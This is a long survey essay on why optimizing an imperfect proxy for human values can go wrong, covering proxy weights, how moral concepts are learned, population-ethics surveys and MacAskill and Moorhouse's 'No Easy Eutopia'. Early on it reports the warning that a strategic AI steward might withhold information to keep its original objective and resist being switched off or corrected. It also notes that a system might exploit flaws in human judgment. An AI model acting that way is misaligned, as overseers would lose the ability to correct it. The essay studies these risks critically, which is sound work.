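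For an AI steward, updating the proxy would be demanding in several ways:

- People would have to know how sensitive every good is, including those they left out because they could not measure them. Neth objects that people who knew this would hardly need a proxy.
- The steward would have to be efficient, lowering an omitted good only when this helps to raise an included one. A wasteful optimizer might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in U. In the worst case, people can avoid a loss only by switching it off immediately.
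- The steward would have to change the world slowly enough for people to notice the effects and respond before the old proxy became harmful.
- People would need to remain able to change the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a sufficiently strategic system might withhold information in order to keep its original objective.

The last requirement conflicts with giving a steward lasting control. If people can replace its objective every year, they have delegated much less than if they choose the objective once. Some changes are also irreversible, so a better proxy might come too late to save a species or a language.

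Neth describes a less demanding policy of letting the optimizer run until things start getting worse, then stopping it and looking for a better proxy. People would only need to know whether true value was rising or falling. Even this can be difficult, because harm may appear years after its cause, and a natural disaster could make a good policy look bad. He still thinks ensuring that people can switch an AI system off is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state.

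### Goods with slightly wrong weights

A developer might write a proxy that includes everything people care about but gets the relative importance of some goods slightly wrong. The first theorem does not apply to such a proxy. Lowering any good now lowers the proxy's value, so the optimizer has a reason to keep some of each.

In the recommender example, suppose the proxy includes all four goods but gives well-being only 90 per cent of its proper weight. The optimizer ends with about 4.6 of well-being and 5.1 of each of the other goods, and V is 19.98 out of a maximum of 20. Halving the proper weight reduces V to 19.4, and leaving well-being out reduces it to 17.3. In this model, the loss grows gradually with the error, and small errors do almost no harm.

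Wang and Huang's model also predicts that agents put too much effort into overweighted aspects of quality and too little into underweighted ones. They treat an aspect as overweighted if its weight in the evaluation is higher than its true weight. This is not quite right, because only relative weights matter, and doubling all of them would not change how an agent divides its effort. An aspect with a slightly inflated weight can still get too little effort if the weights of others are inflated much more.

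*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximizing a proxy can produce a bad result even if the proxy includes every good. The proxy may rise with each good but trade the goods off at the wrong rates. Maximizing it leads to a state where nobody can increase one good without reducing another. Many states usually have this property, and Cross and colleagues prove that even the worst of them scores highest on some proxy of this kind.

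For example, a restaurant's AI system that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. In the recommender example, the worst such state puts everything into a single good, which gives a V of 10. But optimizing a proxy with fixed weights leads close to that state only if the proxy gives the other three goods almost no weight. Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They also place no limit on how wrong the trade-offs may be, so little follows from their theorem about proxies whose weights are only slightly wrong.

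A slightly wrong weight can do much more damage if the proxy also has the wrong shape. Suppose there are 100 goods, and an amount s of any one of them has a true value of 2√s, so each extra unit adds less value than the last. People who have only ever seen about one unit of each good may reasonably conclude that every extra unit is worth 1. They therefore build a proxy that adds up the amounts, but they mistakenly give one good a weight of 1.01 instead of 1.

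Suppose the optimizer has a large fixed stock of resources to divide, and a unit of any good takes the same amount to produce. It puts everything into the overweighted good, because a unit of that good always scores 1 per cent more than a unit of any other. True value is then a tenth of what an equal division would have achieved. If the proxy had included the square roots, the same 1 per cent mistake would have reduced true value by almost nothing.

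## The case from how moral concepts are learned

People may learn their moral concepts from a narrow range of cases, much as someone who has seen only a short stretch of a curve may take it for a straight line and build a faulty proxy from it. In 2018 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that people learn words such as "happy" and "good" from ordinary cases that fit several rules equally well. Two people can therefore learn different rules and not find out until they meet a case unlike any they learned from. If Alexander is right, people's own values may not determine what the true values V are in extreme states, and this problem comes before any error in the proxy U.

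### Learning what "happy" means

Alexander begins with Lewis's observation that correlated measures diverge at their extremes, and applies it to international surveys of happiness. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), Scandinavian countries come first. When they ask how much positive emotion people feel, Latin American countries come first. When they ask how meaningful people find their lives, African countries do.

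Alexander thinks "happiness" is a meaningful word, because everyone can tell that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner with chronic pain. In his view, it refers to a bundle of properties that usually go together, much as "strong" covers both a strong grip and strong arms. Nobody has worked out how much each property counts, since in most conversations it makes no difference.

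He imagines a child whose parents describe the millionaire as happy and the prisoner as sad. After enough examples like these, she uses the word correctly. But the examples do not show whether happiness is positive emotion or satisfaction with one's life. If someone then asks her whether a very satisfied Finn who feels little positive emotion is happier than a less satisfied Costa Rican who feels a lot of it, she will still have an opinion, perhaps because of chance differences in how she formed the concept. Another child with the same lessons might give the opposite answer. The two could agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never notice that they mean different things by the word.

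A simple formula shows why more lessons of the same kind would not help. Let e be a person's positive emotion and s their satisfaction with life, both from 0 to 10. Someone who gives emotion a weight of w rates that person's happiness as

H = w × e + (1 − w) × s

If e and s are equal in every example, H is the same whatever w is, so the examples teach nothing about w. Two people with weights w₁ and w₂ give ratings that differ by

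(w₁ − w₂) × (e − s)

Suppose one person gives e a weight of 0.9 and s a weight of 0.1, and the other does the reverse. If e and s never differ by more than 0.1 in the lives they know about, their ratings never differ by more than 0.08. But if e is 10 and s is 0, the first rates the life at 9 and the second at 1. Their disagreement depends on the gap between e and s, so it can be small even for an extremely good life if both are high.

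In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey doubts that the parts of happiness go together to begin with. He argues that the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle, so people gain meaning by giving up positive emotion. He quotes a chief executive who finds the pressure of running a start-up almost unbearable but draws great energy from the work, and a veteran who both hated and loved war. When Guzey adds other lives to his diagram, some of them both enjoyable and meaningful, this trade-off disappears too. He concludes that nobody can survey all the ways to live, so writers choose the cases that suit their story.

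Guzey is right that Alexander's diagrams are illustrations, not data. But if meaning and positive emotion did conflict, people who weighted them differently would disagree in less extreme cases, which would hardly make extreme states safer. The objection is stronger against the claim that people agree in ordinary cases. Alexander's own evidence also weakens that claim, since the happiness surveys compare countries that exist today.

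### From an ellipse to a transit map

Alexander thinks people learn morality from familiar judgments, such as that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, and find a moral theory plausible largely because it fits those judgments. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules therefore agree about most everyday cases. In his joking example of how they differ at the extremes, utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while believers would have everyone live in giant cubes of semiprecious stone and sing songs of praise.

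At this point he stops using the ellipse with which Lewis explained why the people who score highest on one trait are often not the highest on a correlated trait. Someone with an exceptionally strong grip still tends to have fairly strong arms. But a religious believer would find a universe of euphoric nerve tissue abominable, rather than a second choice.

Alexander replaces the ellipse with the transit map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, passengers can take any line because they all go the same way. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

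The two images imply very different losses. In the normal model, an optimizer with a closely correlated proxy still obtained most of the available gain. On the transit map, it could end up somewhere worse than where it began. The happiness formula also allows this if satisfaction can fall below zero. When e is 10 and s is −10, the person who gives e a weight of 0.9 rates the life at 8, and the person who gives it a weight of 0.1 rates the life at −8. But this only happens if raising one property drives the other far down. Alexander gives vivid examples of this but doesn't argue that it is typical, and few utilitarians or believers would recognize their ideal world in his descriptions.

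Moral agreement about the present world is also less complete than the map implies. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, lists moral views on which today's world is already a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion see one in the more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who give equal weight to everyone in the world see one in the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases. People with such views still live in the same societies, partly because none of them can redesign society alone.

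Views about the long-term future of AI may be splitting in the way Alexander describes. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must keep recognizably human values with people who think it must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. Both groups want to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next.

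### Three theories of a good life

The main philosophical theories of wellbeing are a less fanciful example. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire-satisfaction theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

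Suppose a surgeon can restore the sight of a woman blinded by cataracts. After the operation she will enjoy life more, have something she badly wanted, and be able to read and recognize her friends. All three theorists recommend the operation.

Forethought describes this kind of agreement as a contingent fact about our world. Most ways of helping people give them generally useful things, such as money, education or health. The goods on an objective list also tend to make people's experiences better. A civilization able to design minds could separate properties that go together in humans, as in the three minds below.

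| Designed mind | Hedonist's verdict | Desire-satisfaction theorist's verdict | Objective-list theorist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels constant bliss but has no desires, knowledge or friends | Excellent | Worthless | Poor |
| Has one trivial desire, always satisfied, and feels almost nothing | Nearly worthless | Excellent | Nearly worthless |
| Has deep knowledge and close friends, but feels little pleasure and mostly wants things it cannot have | Poor | Poor | Very good |

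The objective-list theorist calls the first mind poor rather than worthless because many such lists include pleasure. Some philosophers might deny that a mind without desires could feel bliss, and a desire-satisfaction theorist might refuse to count trivial desires. Changes like these would alter entries in the table, but a designer could look for other minds on which the revised theories disagree.

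If an AI steward had to fill a fixed number of computers with one of these designs, each theorist would choose a different one. Forethought calls beings like the first "happiness machines" and points out that either choice could be a mistake. A future full of them might lack almost everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter. But if only experience matters, a civilization of people living rich, ambitious lives would waste resources that could have supported happiness machines.

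A steward could compromise by creating minds that do well on all three theories, but a hedonist would regard the computing power spent on friendship as wasted. Even hedonists would have to settle which experience is best. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions that favour slightly different kinds of optimal pleasure, which he calls hedonium-1, hedonium-2 and so on. These factions would have no reason to disagree about giving a patient painkillers today.

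### Whether one person's values settle the matter

The same conflict can arise within one person. Alexander says his moral intuitions favor following the Red Line, the Green Line and all the others at once, which he can do only while they share a track. Once the lines separate, every destination seems repugnant to him because it violates something else he believes.

Alexander's example is the creation of people. As long as creating and destroying people is hard, a utilitarian can concentrate on making existing people happier. If it became easy, some utilitarians would want to create as many happy people as possible, and others would want to stop creating people so that nobody suffers. He finds both outcomes awful. In the happiness formula, he has no fixed weight w that more careful questioning could reveal. V might then have no definite value in the states where a steward would most need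 to know it.

Alexander concedes that this troubles only moral subjectivists like him, who think morality depends on what people mean by it. Those who believe in moral facts can aim to do what is actually right.

A moral fact would give V a definite value in extreme states, but people would still have to discover that value. Much of their evidence would be intuitions about ordinary cases, which several theories fit equally well. A steward that could not tell which theory was true would face much the same choice as if no theory were true. But its best policy might differ, because a moral fact would make further inquiry worthwhile.

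The computer scientist Wei Dai calls the problem distribution shift in humans. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He suspects that people's values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and are more or less random outside it. Even a well-meaning AI system could push people outside that region by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt. It could also discover options that exploit flaws in their judgment, like a far more addictive video game, while trying to find out what they want most.

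Some AI researchers and other readers disputed this. One argued that a person's values cannot be wrong by their own standard, and that someone comparing two completely alien situations would be indifferent between them instead of ranking them at random. Another pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. Wei Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but noted that both sometimes fail in the same direction, as they may in members of a cult.

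### How people answer questions about extreme cases

Surveys offer some evidence on how consistent people's intuitions are. For *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 5,776 participants across nine experiments how good or bad various imaginary populations would be.

In one experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some as happy as if they were falling in love and the rest as unhappy as if someone were torturing them. On average, they thought about 75 per cent would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. In another experiment, the happiness and unhappiness were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and the average fell to about 62 per cent. The most common answer in that experiment was 51 per cent, which is the answer a classical utilitarian would give.

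These two experiments differed in how extreme the feelings were, but also in whether participants were told that happiness and suffering were equally intense. A third experiment varied the intensity directly. Participants required 72 per cent of people to be happy when both feelings were extreme and 65 per cent when both were mild. This is some evidence that classical and more suffering-focused views diverge as the stakes rise, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

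Population size had a clearer effect. Participants compared two civilizations, one ten times as large as the other, whose inhabitants were all equally happy or all equally unhappy. They rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

| Sizes compared | Average answer, happy civilizations | Average answer, unhappy civilizations |
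|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Participants wanted more happy people when the numbers were in the thousands, but slightly preferred fewer when they were in the billions. A steward that learned only from the answers about thousands would wrongly predict that participants also wanted more people in the billions case. It is less clear whether the steward would be wrong to prefer more people there. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages, yet several participants said they worried about overcrowding. The answers about billions may therefore reflect a familiar practical concern rather than a considered view that fewer happy people are better.

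Participants also combined two rules that often agree, judging a population by its total happiness and by its average. Adding someone happier than average to a happy population raises both. Adding a happy person who is less happy than average raises the total but lowers the average. In the corresponding case for suffering, participants considered 1,000 people in the worst misery imaginable. They tended to think it better to add another 1,000 whose misery was slightly less intense, which raises average happiness but lowers the total. But when asked in general terms, they said it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if those people suffered less than average. In this part of the experiment, 35 per cent of participants favoured the total in general but the average in the specific cases.

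Across the experiment's five comparisons, reflection moved people towards counting total happiness. In one, participants compared 1,000 people at the highest level of happiness, 100, with 100,000 people at level 70. Those told to follow their gut leaned towards the smaller population, and those told to think hard leaned slightly towards the larger one. The exercise was brief, so it does not show where years of reflection would lead them.

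The wording of the question also matters a great deal. The 75 per cent figure means three happy people for each unhappy one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a survey that asked when people would push a button to create a new world. The average answer was roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. People may feel more responsible for a world they create than for one they only judge.

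All these participants answered short online questionnaires, mostly in the United States, and many had trouble with the arithmetic. When two populations had the same total happiness, only 47 per cent recognized this. Stijn Bruers evaluated the study for The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of research. He had only weak confidence in its finding that people think adding a happy person is as good as adding an equally unhappy one is bad, and he expected answers to depend on which populations participants could choose from. David Reinstein, summing up the reviews, called the study a strong start that needed follow-up. The study supports Alexander's claim that one person can hold conflicting rules, but it is weaker evidence about extreme states, since none of the questions involved a redesigned civilization or new kinds of minds.

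### If small differences between humans are fatal

People who learn different rules from the same cases might be as dangerous to one another as a slightly misaligned AI system would be to them. Carlsmith develops this idea in his 2024 essay, starting from Yudkowsky's claim that false beliefs get corrected when they lead to failed predictions, but values that fit every case tested so far do not. An AI system that reflects on its values could therefore end up with almost any values. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument does not apply to humans, who also have tangled motives and resolve them in ways that depend on where they start.

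The argument can be put in three steps, using an imaginary person called Alice:

1. Extreme optimization for values even slightly different from Alice's produces a world that is worth almost nothing by her values.
2. Every other human's values differ at least slightly from hers.
3. Any other human with the power to optimize that hard would therefore produce a world that is worth almost nothing by her values.

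By the same reasoning, Alice should also fear giving such power to her future self, because her values might change slightly after she reads a book or falls in love. Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either.

Some readers will find this conclusion absurd and infer that one of the premises is false. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a much better world than one full of paperclips. If he is right, the first premise is too strong, and learning which differences between humans are harmless could help show which kinds of AI systems to worry about. But nobody has ever held this much power, so we have no direct experience of how humans would use it.

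The conclusion can also be read as a warning about concentrated power. Carlsmith observes that people have never all shared the same values and that they live together partly because laws, rivals and limited resources prevent any one of them from remaking everything. He says this arrangement involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as dictators. On this reading, an AI steward would be dangerous mainly because nobody could stop it, and a human with the same power might be too.

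The two readings are compatible. Even if some small differences are harmless, others might be disastrous, and people may not be able to tell which until a steward acts on them. This is a reason to avoid giving anyone unchecked power, even if the extreme claim in the first premise is false. Carlsmith takes a similar position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and concludes that developers should build systems that follow instructions safely rather than try to build a "sovereign" AI, which would need exactly the right values.

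A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that if adding powerful agents with different values were always bad for Alice, ordinary population growth would be bad for her too. Yet she is probably not worse off among 8 billion people than among 800 million, even though she has a smaller share of the power. This is a good objection to fearing every agent with different values, but it does not apply to a dictator. Alice benefits from other people mainly by trading and cooperating with them, and a dictator would not need her cooperation.

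Dividing power among many agents would not be enough, because some of that power has to belong to agents with good values. Carlsmith notes that a world of competing AI systems might still be worth very little if one wanted staples, another wanted thumbtacks, and none cared about anything good.

### Convergence through reflection

Humans would be less dangerous to one another if they all reached similar values after enough thought. Hedonists and objective-list theorists, for example, might eventually agree about happiness machines. Carlsmith calls such convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Humans share genes, bodies and much of their upbringing, but so do classical and negative utilitarians, whose ideal universes are completely different.

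Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether people will come to agree widely on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject two arguments for optimism, one based on current moral agreement and the other on past moral progress. Alexander's argument suggests a reason to distrust the first, because we would expect people to agree now whether or not they have the same underlying values.

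Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that convergence seems improbable if there is no moral fact, because there would be little to lead different ways of reflecting to the same conclusion. Even if there is such a fact, false but catchy ideas might spread faster than true ones, or early decisions might limit what later generations can choose. These obstacles do not make failure certain. The two philosophers point out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for flight. The comparison helps only if people can recognize a good future as easily as an engineer can recognize a machine that flies.

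In a comment on another of Carlsmith's essays, Wei Dai says that humanity should avoid handing large parts of the universe to AI systems with different values until it has thought much longer about what is right, because it could always hand them over later. Carlsmith replies that a small group of programmers could use the same argument to keep all the power for themselves and decide later whether to share it. Wei Dai answers that a group that refused to share would provoke conflict, and that individuals and small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions alone. In his view, only humanity as a whole has shown that it can keep making philosophical progress.

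### Ordinary kindness

Another reply is that humans do not need identical goals if they care about what other people want. Carlsmith (2024) develops this idea in *Being nicer than Clippy* by contrasting people with Clippy, an imaginary AI system that wants only paperclips. He recalls Yudkowsky asking the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by slow-moving aliens. Fridman agreed that he would not simply kill them all to escape, although their values differed from his. Kind people see someone's wish not to die as a reason not to kill them.

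Carlsmith points out that human bodies use matter and energy that could produce much more pleasure in another form, so a strict utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to replace everyone. Most people also respect boundaries, which such a utilitarian might not. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding group of humans whose main hobby is making paperclips and who fill their garages with them. Their neighbours might find this pointless, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors.

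This weakens the argument that humans are as dangerous to one another as Clippy would be. If Alice gives weight to what Bob wants, his wishes affect her choices even where her other values differ completely from his. She might fill distant galaxies with things he dislikes and still leave him his home and his freedom.

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher commenting on the essay, lists reasons such restraint might not last, without taking a firm position. Agents that respect boundaries could lose out to agents that ignore them whenever they can get away with it. Future technology might also make boundaries harder to defend. AI systems might need allies less than humans do, because they could copy themselves. Yudkowsky thinks human-like kindness depends on specific features of humans, or at least of evolved creatures, and that AI systems will not have it by default.

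People also learn kindness from ordinary cases, in which the other person already exists and has wishes of their own. Carlsmith rejects the view that morality consists only of satisfying preferences, partly because it creates problems when applied to possible people. A steward that could design new people could give them whatever wishes were easiest to satisfy, so respecting what people want gives little guidance about which people to create.

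## The view that near-best futures are a narrow target

An AI steward with slightly wrong values might create a world that its inhabitants would not call a disaster but that achieves almost none of what their civilization could have. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, August 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that very few of the futures open to humanity would achieve most of the available value unless people deliberately aimed for the best outcome.

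### Measuring the value of a future

MacAskill and Moorhouse give extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible" future a value of 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so there is only a one in 10,000 chance of doing at least as well. They place any other future, F, on the scale by comparing it with a gamble:

v(F) = p, if F for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of a best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction

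A future worth 0.5 is therefore as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. The two philosophers call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5 and "near-best" if it is worth at least 0.9.

They test the scale on a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond it. People are free to do almost anything that does not harm others, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the step from today's world to this utopia may be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures.

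Most people would probably refuse to trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of extinction. If they are right that the utopia is the better prospect, its value is above 0.6 and it is already mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is not intuitive, but reply that a gamble can be the better prospect and still be wrong to choose, because nobody should take such a risk with other people's lives. This may explain some of the reluctance, but someone could also think that the sure utopia is better.

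The scale also assumes that, for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. The authors call this a very substantive assumption. Anyone who thinks some futures are too different to compare could not say what fraction of the achievable value a future contains.

### How a wonderful future could fall short

Much of the essay lists mistakes that a rich and free society could make without noticing, many of which concern who exists. For example, some people judge a population by adding up how far each life's wellbeing is above or below some positive level, rather than by total or average happiness. On this view, a future full of happy but very brief digital lives could be worse than an empty one.

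Digital minds might eventually far outnumber biological ones. If people owned them like any other software, most of the minds in existence could be much worse off than necessary. Giving digital minds full voting rights, however, might soon put them in control of society, which anyone who thinks human values are especially important could regard as the loss of nearly everything. Forethought points out that questions like how to treat digital minds often have no answer that all reasonable moral views would accept.

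Small differences between value functions can also build up over time. Suppose two functions agree about what makes a single year good, but one discounts each later year by 2 per cent. In an example adapted from the essay, a policy adopted in 2100 adds one unit of value the next year and removes half a unit every year from 2300 until a million years have passed. With discounting, the loss is about 0.44 units, which is smaller than the gain, so the policy is worthwhile. Without discounting, the loss is about 500,000 units.

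### Multiplying five factors

One flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future if value behaves like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a model in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1.

The average score on each of the five factors is 0.5, so the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. The essay treats the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future in this model, but by its own definition it should have used the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64.

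A civilization that scores 0.8 on each of five factors has a value of 0.33, just over half of 0.64. One that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has a value of 0.05, although its average score is slightly higher (0.81 rather than 0.8).

These results depend heavily on treating the factors as independent and multiplying them. For each version, the table uses the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future.

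| How the five factors combine | Average value, as a share of the best feasible | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, with independent scores | 5% | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, with the same score on every factor | 17% | 13% |
| Averaged, with independent scores | 55% | 62% |

The authors call a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few futures as mostly great, perhaps under 1 per cent, assuming people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. They call more forgiving views "easygoing". Only the view in the first row of the table is fussy by this standard.

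Their case for multiplying rests mainly on analogies. Someone with good friends, work and money but severe depression may have a life much closer to average than to excellent. This suggests that the parts of a good life interact, but not that they multiply. If they multiplied, a life with one score near zero would be worth almost nothing, and few people would say that.

The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make other good decisions too. In a later essay of the series, MacAskill calculates that perfectly correlated factors would raise the average value from 1/32 to 1/6 without improving the average score on any factor. A single decision-maker might then be better than many, even if it did somewhat worse on each factor on average, because it would have some chance of getting everything right.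 He finds this argument intriguing, but says the terrible record of centralized power calls for caution. The argument also doesn't support a steward that has four factors right and one badly wrong.

The number of factors also matters. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that with hundreds of factors the average future would have almost no value. With 100 independent factors, the average product is about 10⁻³⁰. But the 99.99th percentile is only about ten times as high, because nearly all the expected value lies in the best one in 10,000 futures. OscarD, a reader, raised this possibility in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay. If he is right about the real world, a "best feasible" future may fall far short of what is possible.

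Another objection in the critique is that the model multiplies positive numbers, so its result can never be negative. It therefore leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which a civilization spreads suffering wildlife across the universe or punishes wrongdoers excessively. This means the model's average of 0.03 is not an estimate of how good the real future will be.

### Value that grows in proportion to resources

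In its other main argument, the essay classifies value functions by how the most value a civilization could achieve depends on its resources. The simplest possibility is a linear function, where twice the resources can produce twice the value. Someone who measures value by the total happiness in the universe has a linear value function.

If value is linear in resources, a mostly great future has to use most of the resources within reach. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the other galaxies unused would therefore have one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

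The civilization must also use those resources almost as well as possible. If it used 80 per cent of the galaxies and got 60 per cent of the best possible value from each, its future would be worth 0.48, slightly too low to count as mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most uses of resources would do far worse than 60 per cent, because value per unit of resources is probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few uses are enormously better than the rest.

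As evidence, they quote Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who each described moments of joy worth years of ordinary life, though they suspect both men of exaggerating. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the best use of a galaxy, since it concerns the intensity of human experiences. Their better argument is that nobody knows how good experiences in other kinds of minds could be. Anyone who thinks the distribution might be heavy-tailed should give some weight to the possibility of extremely good uses that nobody has discovered.

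Even so, a heavy tail does not show how much a steward with nearly right values would lose. The authors describe what happens when people are not trying especially hard to find the best outcome. A steward that cared about most of what matters would search for good uses of resources, and could find some much better than the typical use. But it would do badly if its values were wrong about what distinguishes the very best uses from the others.

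MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside two other unbounded possibilities. If value grew faster than resources, it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. If value grew more slowly than resources but without limit, this view would have most of the problems of both linear and bounded value.

### Value with an upper limit

Linear value has consequences that many people reject. For example, it implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system. One way to avoid this is to suppose value is bounded, meaning it can never exceed some fixed amount however many resources a civilization has.

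If the limit applies to the whole universe, it makes little practical difference. Suppose the rest of the universe already contains a million units of good things, and humanity can add at most one more. Each addition counts for slightly less than the one before, but humanity's whole contribution is too small for the decline to matter, so value is nearly linear in anything humanity can do. This assumes the universe contains a great many other civilizations, which the authors think very likely because the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe.

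The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. If the limit is low enough, a civilization can get close to it with a small share of the available resources. How easily a future can be near-best then depends on how the value function combines good and bad things.

Suppose x star systems of good things have a value of x/(x + 1), and the same amount of bad things has an equal negative value. A common-sense utopia around one star is then worth 0.5, and no future can be worth more than 1. There are two ways to value a future that contains both goods and bads. One applies the formula to each separately and then subtracts the value lost to the bads from the value of the goods. The other subtracts the amount of bads from the amount of goods and then applies the formula. The table compares both methods with linear value for a civilization that can reach 10²² stars, the essay's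 figure for the affectable universe.

| Future | Linear value | Goods and bads separately | Goods minus bads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common-sense utopia at one star | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goods at every star | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Goods at every star except one, which has bads | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| Goods at 60% of stars and bads at 40% | 0.2 | about 0 | about 1 |
| Equal goods and bads, plus a common-sense utopia at one star | about 0 | about 0 | 0.5 |

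If good and bad things are totalled separately, one star's worth of bad things cancels half the value of all the other stars. This is proportionally like spending four millionths of a cent of the world's $400 trillion in wealth on something harmful. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, an even smaller proportion could outweigh everything good.

Subtracting first produces the easygoing kind of value function. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it makes mostly great futures easy to reach, but give several reasons to doubt it:

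- Adding one star to a universe evenly split between good and bad raises its value from that of extinction to mostly great. They find it strange that such a tiny change could matter so much.
- Counting only humanity's difference can lead someone to prefer one option even when another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value in the universe as a whole.
- If there is also a lower limit, then in an already terrible world someone might accept a gamble that could add vastly more suffering. If there is no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one, which makes extinction look attractive.

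OscarD suggested avoiding the first problem by multiplying average wellbeing by a number that rises more and more slowly as the population grows. Adding one star's worth of happy people to an enormous population would then change very little. MacAskill agrees in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, and notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, but MacAskill thinks the other problems remain. OscarD himself leans towards linear value.

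These objections are serious, but linear value also has an odd consequence in the 0.001 per cent gamble. The paper's conclusion that most plausible views are fussy is partly a judgment about which oddities are easier to accept. Finding more kinds of fussy views than easygoing ones does not make fussiness more likely to be correct.

Someone unsure which view is right could average the values that the views assign to a future, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. In the authors' example, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, its average value is 0.53, which makes it a mostly great future. The authors reject this method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that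 the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, just because more was at stake on that view.

The methods they prefer give unbounded views more influence but can disagree with each other. They compare a cautious option, which gives a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, with a riskier one that gives a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The cautious option ranks far ahead under simple averaging, slightly ahead after adjusting for how widely each view's values vary, and far behind when the views are compared in pairs.

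### Lost value and bad outcomes

A future can be wonderful even if it achieves only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one may sound barren or hollow, though its joy, freedom and discovery could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. Futures worse than extinction have negative value on this scale, so a small positive value means only that much better futures were possible.

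Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile therefore differs from MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that eutopia is a narrow target. Yudkowsky predicts a future with almost nothing of worth in it, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right even if every steward with roughly human values created a delightful world.

Suppose value is linear in resources, and a steward settles every galaxy but uses the resources only a thousandth as well as possible. The steward loses 99.9 per cent of the achievable value, but the resulting future is still at least 10¹⁹ times as valuable as a common-sense utopia around one star.

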